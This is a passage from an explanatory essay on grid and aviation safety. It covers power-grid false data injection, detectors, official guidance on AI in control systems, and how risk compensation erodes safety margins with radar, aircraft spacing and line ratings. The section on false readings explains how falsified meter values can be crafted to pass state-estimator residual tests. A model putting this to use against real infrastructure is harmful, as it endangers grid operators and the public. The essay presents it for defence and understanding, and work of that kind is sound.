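Operators notice blinding more easily than deception because they expect readings to keep arriving, so a gap is a sign of trouble. False readings that match their expectations give them no reason to look elsewhere. The advantage disappears if the software does not mark the gap. In 2003, without any attack, FirstEnergy's frozen charts and silent alarms made its system appear normal.

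Operators can also notice a loss of view more easily than they can explain it. A dead screen could mean a broken cable, a botched update or an intruder, as the small Polish plant found. MITRE ATT&CK lists no standard method for detecting this kind of attack. But a blinded crew can often act safely before it knows the cause by going to the equipment, while a deceived crew first has to discover that it needs to.

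### False readings that agree with each other

A state estimator's output is harder to falsify than a single gauge's because the estimator combines many readings. Its residual test detects a single false reading. In the two-meter example, the meters on one line read 100 and 104 megawatts, the estimate was 100.8, and the weighted sum of squared residuals, J, was 0.80, well below the limit of 3.84. If someone adds 50 megawatts to the first reading only, J rises to about 106.

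If the same 50 megawatts goes on both readings, they become 150 and 154. The estimate moves to

x = (0.25 × 150 + 0.0625 × 154) / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 150.8 MW

The residuals are still −0.8 and 3.2 megawatts, so J is still 0.80 and the test passes, even though the estimate is now wrong by half the true flow.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter published the general result in 2009. In the linear DC approximation, the readings are

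z = Hx + e

where H is a matrix calculated from the map of the network. The estimator finds a state x̂, and the residuals are z − Hx̂. Now suppose an attacker adds false amounts a to the readings, with

a = Hc

for some list of numbers c. These are the changes that perfect sensors would show if the state of the grid really had shifted by c. The estimator therefore shifts its answer by c, and the new residuals are

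(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The c cancels, so J keeps its old value whatever c is. In the example, c is 50 and H is a column of two ones, because both meters measure the same flow. Engineers call this attack false data injection. The residual test cannot detect it, because the false readings still fit a possible state of the grid.

A false estimate also distorts everything calculated from it. If the line's limit were 140 megawatts, contingency analysis would start from an overload that did not exist, and operators might pay power stations to relieve it. False readings in the other direction could hide a real overload.

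The attacker needs to know the network well and falsify every reading that a real shift would change. The attack is also harder to construct against the full power flow equations, which are not linear. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland used simpler methods, opening switches or wrecking equipment. The result shows that passing the residual test does not prove the readings are genuine, but it gives little indication of how likely such an attack is.

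### One meter that the attacker cannot reach

An independent measurement can expose the false readings. Suppose a third meter, with a standard error of 2 megawatts, sends its readings by a separate route and shows 101 megawatts. The three readings are now 150, 154 and 101. The best estimate is about 129, and J is about 345, whereas ordinary noise would push J above 6 only 5 per cent of the time.

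The operators now know that something is wrong, but many estimators respond to a failed test by discarding the reading that fits worst. Here that is the third meter's reading, the only one that is not falsified. Without it, the other two readings agree again and J falls back to 0.80. The software therefore has to record which meter has the protected route and treat a conflict with that meter as a possible attack.

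The same reasoning applies to a whole grid. If engineers protect a set of meters that can determine the state by themselves, any false shift c would require changing at least one protected reading, which the attacker cannot do. In the linear model, this takes as many well-chosen meters as there are unknowns, or thousands on a large grid. Companies are more likely to start with the lines whose limits matter most.

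### Whether machine learning helps or hurts

A learned detector can use information that the residual test ignores. Suppose a model predicts the line's flow from the weather, the time of day and the previous hour, with a standard error of about 10 megawatts. If it predicts about 100 megawatts, an estimate of 150.8 is about five standard errors away and is worth checking, even if the meters agree with one another. The model helps most when its inputs come from a source the attacker has not reached, such as a weather service.

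A slower attack would be harder to spot. If the false amount grew by 1 megawatt an hour, it would reach 50 megawatts in about two days without any sudden jump. A detector regularly retrained on recent readings could treat the false level as normal. Comparing the readings with a forecast that doesn't use them avoids this problem but loses some accuracy.

Researchers have trained many detectors for false data injection, usually by adding simulated attacks to simulated readings from standard test grids. These tests are useful for comparing methods, but the detector often faces the same kind of attack in the test as in training. Attacks also make up a large share of the test data, whereas in a control room they would be extremely rare. A detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks, raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal readings and runs every five minutes would make 105,120 checks a year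 and produce about 1,050 false alarms, or three a day. If one attack happened that year, its alarm would arrive among a thousand false ones. American controllers came to ignore 44 per cent of conflict alerts near airports, although those alerts were more often genuine than this detector's would be.

The number of false alarms per day is therefore more informative than accuracy, and a fair test would include types of attack that the detector's developers did not choose. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 checks would leave about one false alarm a year, which an engineer could investigate properly. But the detector would probably miss more attacks, and the operators would need to know how many.

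Learned estimators and detectors also share a weakness of neural networks. Researchers have repeatedly found that small, deliberately chosen changes to a network's input can make it give a confident wrong answer. These inputs almost never occur by chance, so random testing rarely finds them. Good accuracy on noisy or missing data is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when someone is trying to fool it. The safeguard suggested for learned estimators, running the residual test on their output, does not help either, since false readings of the form Hc pass that test.

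A more immediate concern is that a learned estimator can fill gaps in the readings. If attackers cut off readings from 30 wind and solar farms, the estimator could infer their output from the weather forecast, and the control room's display would look complete. In Poland, those estimates might have been roughly right, because the sites kept generating. But CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, and if they had, the display could have shown power that the sites were no longer producing. Operators notice when readings disappear, but filling the gaps can turn that loss into something close to deception. Showing estimates in a different colour, with the time of the last real reading, would still alert operators to the missing data.

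Attackers also have machine learning. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written much of the destructive program used against the Polish manufacturer. The code was not especially good, since one of its shortcuts made the program slower.

### Checking the picture another way

The most useful defences do not depend on recognising a particular attack. MITRE recommends a separate communications channel for checking data from the main one, and digital signatures that show whether a message was changed in transit. Signatures do not help if the attacker controls the device that signs the messages. The second channel must be independent all the way to the sensor. In the Washington collision, the controller's screen and the airliner's warning system both drew on the same altimeter.

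Physical cross-checks can expose false data by comparing it with other things people can observe. If a display shows a turbine running at full power, the fuel the plant is burning, the flow on the line leaving the plant and the noise in the turbine hall should be consistent with that. An attacker would have to falsify several systems to pass this check, and somebody standing next to the turbine is very hard to fool.

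Companies can also limit how far an intruder can reach. E-ISAC suggested that each workstation should control only part of the network, so that whoever seizes one cannot open every switch. CERT Polska wants companies to trust private mobile networks no more than the internet, to stop devices on them from contacting each other unnecessarily, and to replace factory passwords. These measures loosen the coupling between sites and remove some hidden interactions, so they are more like the separate air routes used in air traffic control than like an additional display.

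In 2016, ICS-CERT advised writing and practising plans for responding to an attack, on the assumption that the control system is actively working against safe operation. This is stricter than planning for a breakdown, when a reading that looks right probably is, and a switch that someone has closed stays closed. E-ISAC proposed adapting two of grid operators' own methods to computer systems. In a contingency analysis, staff would examine the effects of losing each system and prepare for the next loss. In the equivalent of load shedding, they would disconnect the parts of the network that they can do without.

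Manual operation needs the same preparation. The Polish plant recovered quickly because it had saved copies of its control programs, and the Ukrainian companies recovered because people could work the switches by hand. Both abilities decline if nobody uses them. An AI adviser that handles routine switching well would give operators fewer chances to practise.

According to The Record, CERT Polska asks companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which goes further than the European Union's current rules. Without the plant's low-priority report, nobody would have known that the mobile network offered a way in. The drawback is that somebody has to read many reports of failures that turn out to be contractor errors.

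### Official guidance on AI in control systems

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint advice on using AI in the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice sets out four principles, as CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) reported, and the first is to understand the particular risks that AI brings to such systems.

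CISA and its partners warn that process models can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed. Both can happen without an attacker, but each would make an attacker's work easier. Operators used to a slightly inaccurate model could easily blame drift when its output stops matching the plant. And if staff come to accept an AI adviser's recommendation in place of a safety check, anyone who can alter the adviser's data can get past the check.

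The guidance is advice to the companies that own and run infrastructure, and its effect will depend on how they apply it. The hardest decision is whether an AI tool may send commands. In 2016, ICS-CERT had already recommended that systems that only need to monitor a process receive data through hardware that physically allows traffic in only one direction. An AI tool connected this way could not open a switch, though it could still mislead operators if someone tampered with it or its data.

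## Ship radar, aircraft spacing and power-line ratings: when better awareness leads to smaller margins

In the cases so far, tools stopped working, misled people or went unread. When a tool works well, operators can keep the added safety margin or use it to run the system closer to its limits. Three technologies that didn't need AI gave them this choice. Radar let ships keep their speed in fog, better altimeters let airliners fly closer together, and hourly temperature forecasts now let American grid companies load many power lines more heavily.

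### Seat belts and the demand for risk

The theory of risk compensation, which holds that people take more risks when they feel better protected, was about individuals before anyone applied it to companies. The economist Sam Peltzman conducted its best-known test in 1975, when he studied safety features that the US government had required in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists them as seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that such rules had "not affected the highway death rate". He argued that drivers have a demand for risk, so they used the protection to drive less carefully, and that more deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

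Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no change in behaviour.

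Compensation can also be partial, as most studies have found. Suppose a device would cut deaths by 40 per cent if everyone drove as before, but deaths fall by only 25 per cent. Compensation has then offset 15 of the 40 points, or 38 per cent of the benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation but judged that the direct benefits of the devices far outweighed it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought it was large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely.

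Many of these studies used national totals, which cannot show who bought the safer cars. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) used data on individual drivers. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags and anti-lock brakes, but the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

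The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He thought people had a target level of risk and adjusted their behaviour until they returned to it. If he was right, a safety device would reduce risk only temporarily unless it also lowered the target. Yet road deaths per person in the United States have roughly halved since 1970. Wilde's supporters could reply that the target fell too, but the theory is hard to test if any result can be explained by a change in the target.

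Compensation does appear complete among Formula One drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined the sport from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safety changes, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to turn any gain in safety into speed, and a company that earns money from every extra megawatt or flight has a similar incentive.

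### The law of stretched systems

Perrow wrote that better brakes on lorries did not reduce the number of accidents on mountain roads, because drivers who trusted their brakes went faster to save time and money.

David Woods, an engineer who studies how organisations cope with surprises, calls the general pattern the law of stretched systems. According to Counter Errorism's *Episode 15*, he argues that leaders rarely use a new capability to lighten the workload or build a buffer, and instead use it to get more out of the system. In his lecture *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods adds that such adaptations keep a system working but can make it brittle later if nobody manages them.

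Risk compensation and Woods's law can cause the same loss of margin in different ways. In risk compensation, a driver who feels safer may speed up without thinking about it. Under Woods's law, a company manager may accept more traffic while the operators who lose the margin have no say. The system can therefore become riskier even when its operators are as careful as ever.

Woods's law describes a tendency and does not predict how much of a gain a company will use. It also has exceptions. Western utilities, for example, cut an operating limit after the 1996 blackout, but they were responding to a disaster, which is a stronger reason to add margin than a new tool is.

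### Radar in fog

Suppose two ships are heading straight towards each other in fog, and each crew can see half a nautical mile. At 20 knots each, they have 45 seconds between sighting each other and colliding. At 5 knots each, they have three minutes. Radar that detects the other ship 12 miles away would give them 18 minutes even at 20 knots. A fast ship with radar can therefore be safer than a slow one without it, provided the officers read the radar correctly. If they misread it at 20 knots and discover their mistake only when the other ship appears, they have 45 seconds to avoid a collision.

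In July 1956, the passenger liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* collided near the Nantucket lightship, off Massachusetts, killing 51 people. Each had detected the other on radar. The *Andrea Doria* was in fog but had slowed only from about 23 knots to about 22. As the ships approached each other, the *Andrea Doria* turned left to pass on one side while the *Stockholm* turned right to pass on the other. WorkBoat's *Learning from Experience, Part III* calls this a "classic radar-assisted collision" and faults the officers on both ships for not taking adequate action.

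Radar of that period showed where a ship was, but an officer had to plot several positions to work out where it was going. A small turn by the other ship could take minutes to show. Perrow discussed collisions between ships that had each other on radar and would have passed safely if neither had turned. Radar gave each officer earlier information and an earlier chance to react, so two sensible manoeuvres could combine into a collision.

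Collisions in the English Channel area rose from 60 in the eight years to May 1963 to 94 in the next eight, an increase of 57 per cent (Phillips, 1975, *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*). Phillips thought radar was quite likely responsible because it had encouraged mariners to take greater risks than the equipment justified. The figures only weakly support this, because many ships already had radar in the earlier period and worldwide seaborne trade more than doubled during the 1960s, although ships also became larger. A fair test would compare collisions per voyage in fog for ships with and without radar.

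Later evidence shows that ships often combine high speed with poor use of radar. More than half of the vessels in fog collisions had failed to keep a proper lookout by radar, according to the JTSB, Japan's transport safety investigator, which also lists failure to keep a safe speed among the causes. Professional Mariner's *Collisions and Their Causes*, a review of a standard work on the subject, says collisions have continued despite decades of new technology. It lists the usual causes as poor lookout, late action on radar information, too few crew, fatigue and excessive speed.

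None of this proves that radar made ships go faster. Ships also have schedules to keep, and Perrow thought schedule pressure was one reason the sea was more dangerous than the air. But nobody calculated how much extra speed radar justified or measured how often officers misread it, so shipping lost some of its margin without anyone knowing how much. The international collision rules agreed in 1972 require ships to keep to a safe speed and officers to consider the limitations of their radar, but leave officers to judge what speed is safe.

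### Halving the space between airliners

Aviation made a similar change with far more calculation. Altimeters rely on air pressure, which changes more slowly with height in thin air. A pressure error of one hectopascal, about a thousandth of normal sea-level pressure, makes an altimeter wrong by about 27 feet at sea level and 88 feet at 35,000 feet. For this reason, as jets began to fill the upper levels in 1958, regulators required 2,000 feet of vertical spacing between aircraft above 29,000 feet and 1,000 feet between those below.

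The wider spacing raised fuel bills because it left aircraft fewer altitudes to choose from. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, 2,000-foot spacing gives seven usable levels and 1,000-foot spacing gives 13. PARMO's *Safety Seminar* (2026), by the organisation that monitors spacing over the Pacific, puts the fuel penalty at about 1 per cent for every 1,000 feet an aircraft flies below its best altitude.

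Regulators began assessing the narrower spacing in 1982, judged it technically feasible in 1988 and introduced it over the North Atlantic in 1997. Europe followed in 2002, the United States in 2005 and the last areas in 2011. An aircraft must be able to hold its altitude automatically, alert the crew when it strays and report its altitude to controllers. National authorities must approve each operator and its maintenance. Most major airlines on ocean routes recovered the cost of the equipment within a year from fuel savings alone.

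There is also a safety target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical spacing, with no more than half from technical causes such as altimeter error. Regional agencies estimate the risk every year. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives the 2025 estimates for Asia and the Pacific in its *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory Group* (2026).

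| Airspace | Technical risk | Risk from human and coordination errors | Total (target: 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| Australia and neighbours | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| South-East Asia | 1.36 | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| China | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The altimeters have worked as engineers promised. Technical risk is below its limit of 2.5 everywhere in the table, and in the Pacific it is less than a twentieth of that limit. The Pacific misses the target because of human error, often when one control centre hands an aircraft to another with the wrong altitude or time. At the 2025 rate, the Pacific's roughly two million flight hours a year would produce a fatal accident about once every 64 years, compared with once a century at the target rate.

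PARMO (2025) estimated a higher Pacific risk for the year before, 2024, at 25.4, or five times the target. That year had 90 reported deviations, in which aircraft spent a total of 880 minutes at a wrong or unexpected altitude. Coordination errors between control centres accounted for 53 of the deviations. In one case, two aircraft had the same flight identification, and nobody acted properly on the software's alerts about the duplication. The software was keeping space clear for only one of the aircraft, and the other flew for four hours without that protection. In another case, the software kept a flight plan from the previous day, and controllers did not act on multiple warnings for 45 minutes.

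The narrower spacing does not account for all of this excess risk. An aircraft at a level assigned to another is just as dangerous whether the next level is 1,000 or 2,000 feet away, and wider spacing would leave fewer levels, each busier. Wider spacing helps more when an aircraft strays partway towards the next level. But regulators justified the narrower spacing mainly by improving altimeter accuracy, which does not correct a controller's mistake.

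### Checking an error that no crew can see

As in the Washington collision, a wrong altimeter can mislead controllers and other aircraft's warning systems as well as the crew. If an aircraft's altimeter reads 35,000 feet when the aircraft is really at 34,100, the old spacing would still leave it 1,100 feet above an aircraft flying correctly at the next level down, while the new spacing would leave it 100 feet above.

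Monitoring agencies therefore measure the height by comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a weather model's estimate of how high that pressure level is at that place and time. In September 2025, this method exposed an error of at least 900 feet in a Cessna business jet. PARMO says mechanics traced the error to failed rubber hoses and repaired it within five days. ICAO reports that monitoring in the United States and the Pacific has identified 278 aircraft with large errors since 2016.

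The monitoring programme normally requires an operator to have only two aircraft of each type group checked every two years or 1,000 flight hours, whichever is longer, so a leak could go unnoticed for some time. One jet showed an error of 350 feet in May 2024, but the agency did not issue a report until October. In 2026 the case was still open and the aircraft's approval status was unknown. Interference with satellite signals, which is becoming more common, can also disrupt the checks.

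Low estimates may also reflect poor reporting. Several control regions in southern Asia, including Delhi and Hanoi, reported no deviations in some months of the past three years, and the monitoring agency suspects that some deviations went unreported. That is a reason to doubt the 0.11 estimate for human error in South Asia. MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) likewise finds Middle Eastern risk well below target but warns that incomplete traffic data and inadequate reporting limit the monitoring.

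### Line ratings that follow the weather

A power line heats up as it carries more current, and it needs to stay below a maximum temperature. Its rating is the most power it can carry within that limit. Many companies calculated ratings for a fixed air temperature or one for each season, although a line loses heat more easily in cold air. Ignoring sunshine and wind, the current that brings a line to its maximum temperature is roughly proportional to

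√(T_line − T_air)

Suppose a power line can safely reach 100°C and is rated at 1,000 megawatts for air at 40°C. At 20°C it could carry about 1,155 megawatts, 15 per cent more. At 45°C it could carry only 957, so a fixed 1,000-megawatt rating would be too high on the hottest days. The federal energy regulator's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (FERC Order 881, 2022) requires American grid companies to recalculate ratings at least every hour from up-to-date temperature forecasts. FERC noted that fixed ratings could restrict flows unnecessarily in cool weather and create safety problems in hot weather.

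The order therefore increases the margin on some days and reduces it on others. On most days the air is cooler than the fixed assumption, so hourly ratings mainly release capacity, but they also use up an accidental reserve that protected against errors unrelated to temperature. In Ohio in 2003, a line carrying 44 per cent of its rated power touched a tree that was too tall, a hazard no temperature forecast would have shown.

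Forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and under the order companies use hourly ratings for requests to send power that end within ten days and seasonal ratings for later ones. They can apply a temporary alternative rating when safety requires it, but have to disclose it. They have to prepare the forecasts in line with good industry practice, which leaves them some judgement about how much to allow for error.

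Such an allowance lowers the example line's rating. If the forecast is 20°C with a standard error of 2 degrees, a cautious company could rate the line for 26°C and get 1,111 megawatts instead of 1,155, still 11 per cent above the fixed rating. With a standard error of 5 degrees, for a forecast several days ahead, it would rate the line for 35°C and get only 1,041 megawatts. Temperature forecasts further ahead than that add little to a seasonal average.

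The order also requires separate emergency ratings for contingency analysis. Most equipment can carry extra current for a short time without damage, so the analysis can let a line briefly exceed its normal rating after another line fails. That gives the grid more usable capacity, but operators have to reduce the line's load before that time runs out. Dynamic ratings also account for wind, cloud or the line's measured sag. FERC said dynamic ratings could be more accurate but did not require them.

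### Late and uneven compliance

The order called for companies to finish by July 2025, but several regional grid operators got extensions. California's operator wanted to coordinate the software changes with two major market projects, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Motion for Extension* (2025). RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Implementation Delay for ISO-NE Order 881 Compliance* reports that New England's operator received 17 more months. MISO, the Midwestern coordinator, blamed delays by its software supplier and asked to wait until December 2028, according to RTO Insider's coverage of *ambient-adjusted ratings (AARs)*. *FERC Gives MISO 3 More Years on Ambient-Adjusted Ratings* reports that FERC agreed to an extension of almost three years.

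Burns & McDonnell's *Smart Budgeting Can Keep Utilities Ahead of FERC 881 Compliance Curve*, by an engineering consultancy, gives these deadlines:

| Region | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New York | April 2026 |
| Central plains (SPP) | September 2026 |
| California and New England | December 2026 |
| MISO and PJM | December 2028 |

PJM planned the changeover for 4 March 2026, according to its presentation *FERC-881* (Le, 2026). The December 2028 date may only be the latest that PJM could finish.

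PJM prepared in part by testing the new ratings while the old ones were still in use. From December, transmission companies had to maintain two sets of rating tables and copy any change in the old set to the new one, either immediately or every week or two. Running the two side by side lets engineers catch errors before operators rely on the new ratings. But copying data between models often causes mismatches, as NERC found when it compared solar plants' settings.

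### One line, two limits

A hypothetical power line shows how risk changes when a company uses a better tool to raise a limit. The line fails if its flow exceeds 1,000 megawatts. Operators can only estimate the flow, with a standard error of 50 megawatts. They keep the estimate at or below 850 megawatts, three standard errors below the failure point. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the real flow exceeds 1,000 megawatts when the estimate is 850 is 0.135 per cent.

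A new tool, perhaps a learned state estimator, halves the standard error to 25 megawatts. The company raises the limit from 850 to 925 megawatts, which is again three standard errors below 1,000, so the risk looks the same.

Now suppose the tool silently returns to the old error 1 per cent of the time. During those periods, 925 is only one and a half standard errors from failure, and the chance of exceeding 1,000 is 6.7 per cent. The overall risk is

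0.99 × 0.135% + 0.01 × 6.7% = 0.20%

which is about half as much again as before the company had the tool. If the limit had stayed at 850, the risk would be about 0.001 per cent, even with the same silent failures.

| Limit | Risk if the tool always works | Risk if it silently fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 850 MW | Practically zero | About 0.001% |
| 887.5 MW | 0.0003% | 0.013% |
| 925 MW | 0.135% | 0.20% |

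The company could set the limit at 887.5 megawatts, which would keep half of the extra capacity and reduce the risk to about a tenth of its original level.

Most of the harm comes from people not knowing about the failure. If the company knew that the tool failed 1 per cent of the time, but not when, it could restore the original risk by setting the limit at about 921 megawatts. If the tool also showed when it had failed, operators could return to 850 during those periods and use 925 otherwise. When FirstEnergy's alarm software failed silently in 2003, it gave operators neither piece of information.

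These sums assume that the tool's failures happen at random. If the line reaches its limit in 5 per cent of hours, and all the failures happen during those hours, the tool is wrong in a fifth of them. The risk at the 925 limit is then about 1.4 per cent, more than ten times the intended level. This is a serious possibility for learned models, because their errors in independent tests grew sharply when researchers pushed demand towards the grid's limit.

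### The case for using the capacity

Companies can reasonably use some of the gain instead of keeping it all as margin, because unused capacity wastes money and fuel. Narrower aircraft spacing lets airlines burn less fuel, and controllers reported having more flexibility and better routes to offer. A grid company that raises a limit on a cool day can bring in cheaper power or connect a solar park that would otherwise have to wait. Extra capacity can also help in an emergency, when operators need another route for the power.

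A small margin based on measured errors may also be safer than a large one based on assumed errors. Suppose the company believed its old standard error was 50 megawatts, but it was really 80. The chance of exceeding 1,000 megawatts at the old limit of 850 was then about 3 per cent, not 0.135 per cent. If installing the tool leads engineers to measure its errors properly, and the new standard error is 25, the chance at the new limit of 925 is 0.135 per cent. Even if the error returns to 80 for 1 per cent of the time, the overall risk is about 0.31 per cent, a tenth of what it was.

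This argument depends on measuring the error in real operation, including unusual conditions. Relying on a supplier's figure from a test on ordinary days would replace one unmeasured margin with a smaller one that is also unmeasured.

### Managed and unnoticed reductions

A company can manage a reduction in safety margins only if it decides beforehand how much risk is acceptable. Because aviation has a risk target, Pacific airspace can be judged too risky even though no aircraft have collided there. Ships in fog had no such target, so officers and owners could disagree about whether a given speed was reckless, and a collision was often the first clear evidence that it was.

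The next requirement is a check that does not share the tool's errors. Satellite measurements can expose a faulty altimeter because they do not depend on air pressure. A proposal to halve vertical aircraft spacing again, to 500 feet, could remove this advantage because the aircraft would also determine their height by satellite. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* finds that such aircraft could theoretically meet the safety target by a small margin, though other problems remain, including one with collision avoidance systems. But if aircraft and monitoring agencies both relied on satellites, interference could affect both at once, so the agencies would need a different independent check.

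Regulators are also considering a less drastic step, extending 1,000-foot spacing above 41,000 feet. The FAA's *NAARMO 2025 ASE TIM Executive Summary* (2025) describes a meeting that compared measured altimeter errors above and below that height. Measuring the errors before changing the spacing is the right order.

Somebody also has to be willing to widen the margin again when the check gives a bad result. Estimated risk in the Pacific was 18.6 for 2023, 25.4 for 2024 and 8.05 for 2025, all above the target of 5, but the 1,000-foot spacing stayed in place. Controllers received more training and engineers changed the software. That probably made more sense than removing half the flight levels, because most of the risk came from coordination errors, but it also means the target worked more like a warning than a limit.

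Margins become harder to restore as people depend more on the extra capacity gained by reducing them. Airlines build schedules around extra flight levels, and solar park owners expect to use their grid connections once they have them. At Washington's Reagan airport, a request for fewer arrivals failed before the 2025 collision because it was considered "too political". A grid company could avoid some of this pressure by selling the extra 75 megawatts on terms that let operators withdraw them at short notice whenever the tool fails its check.
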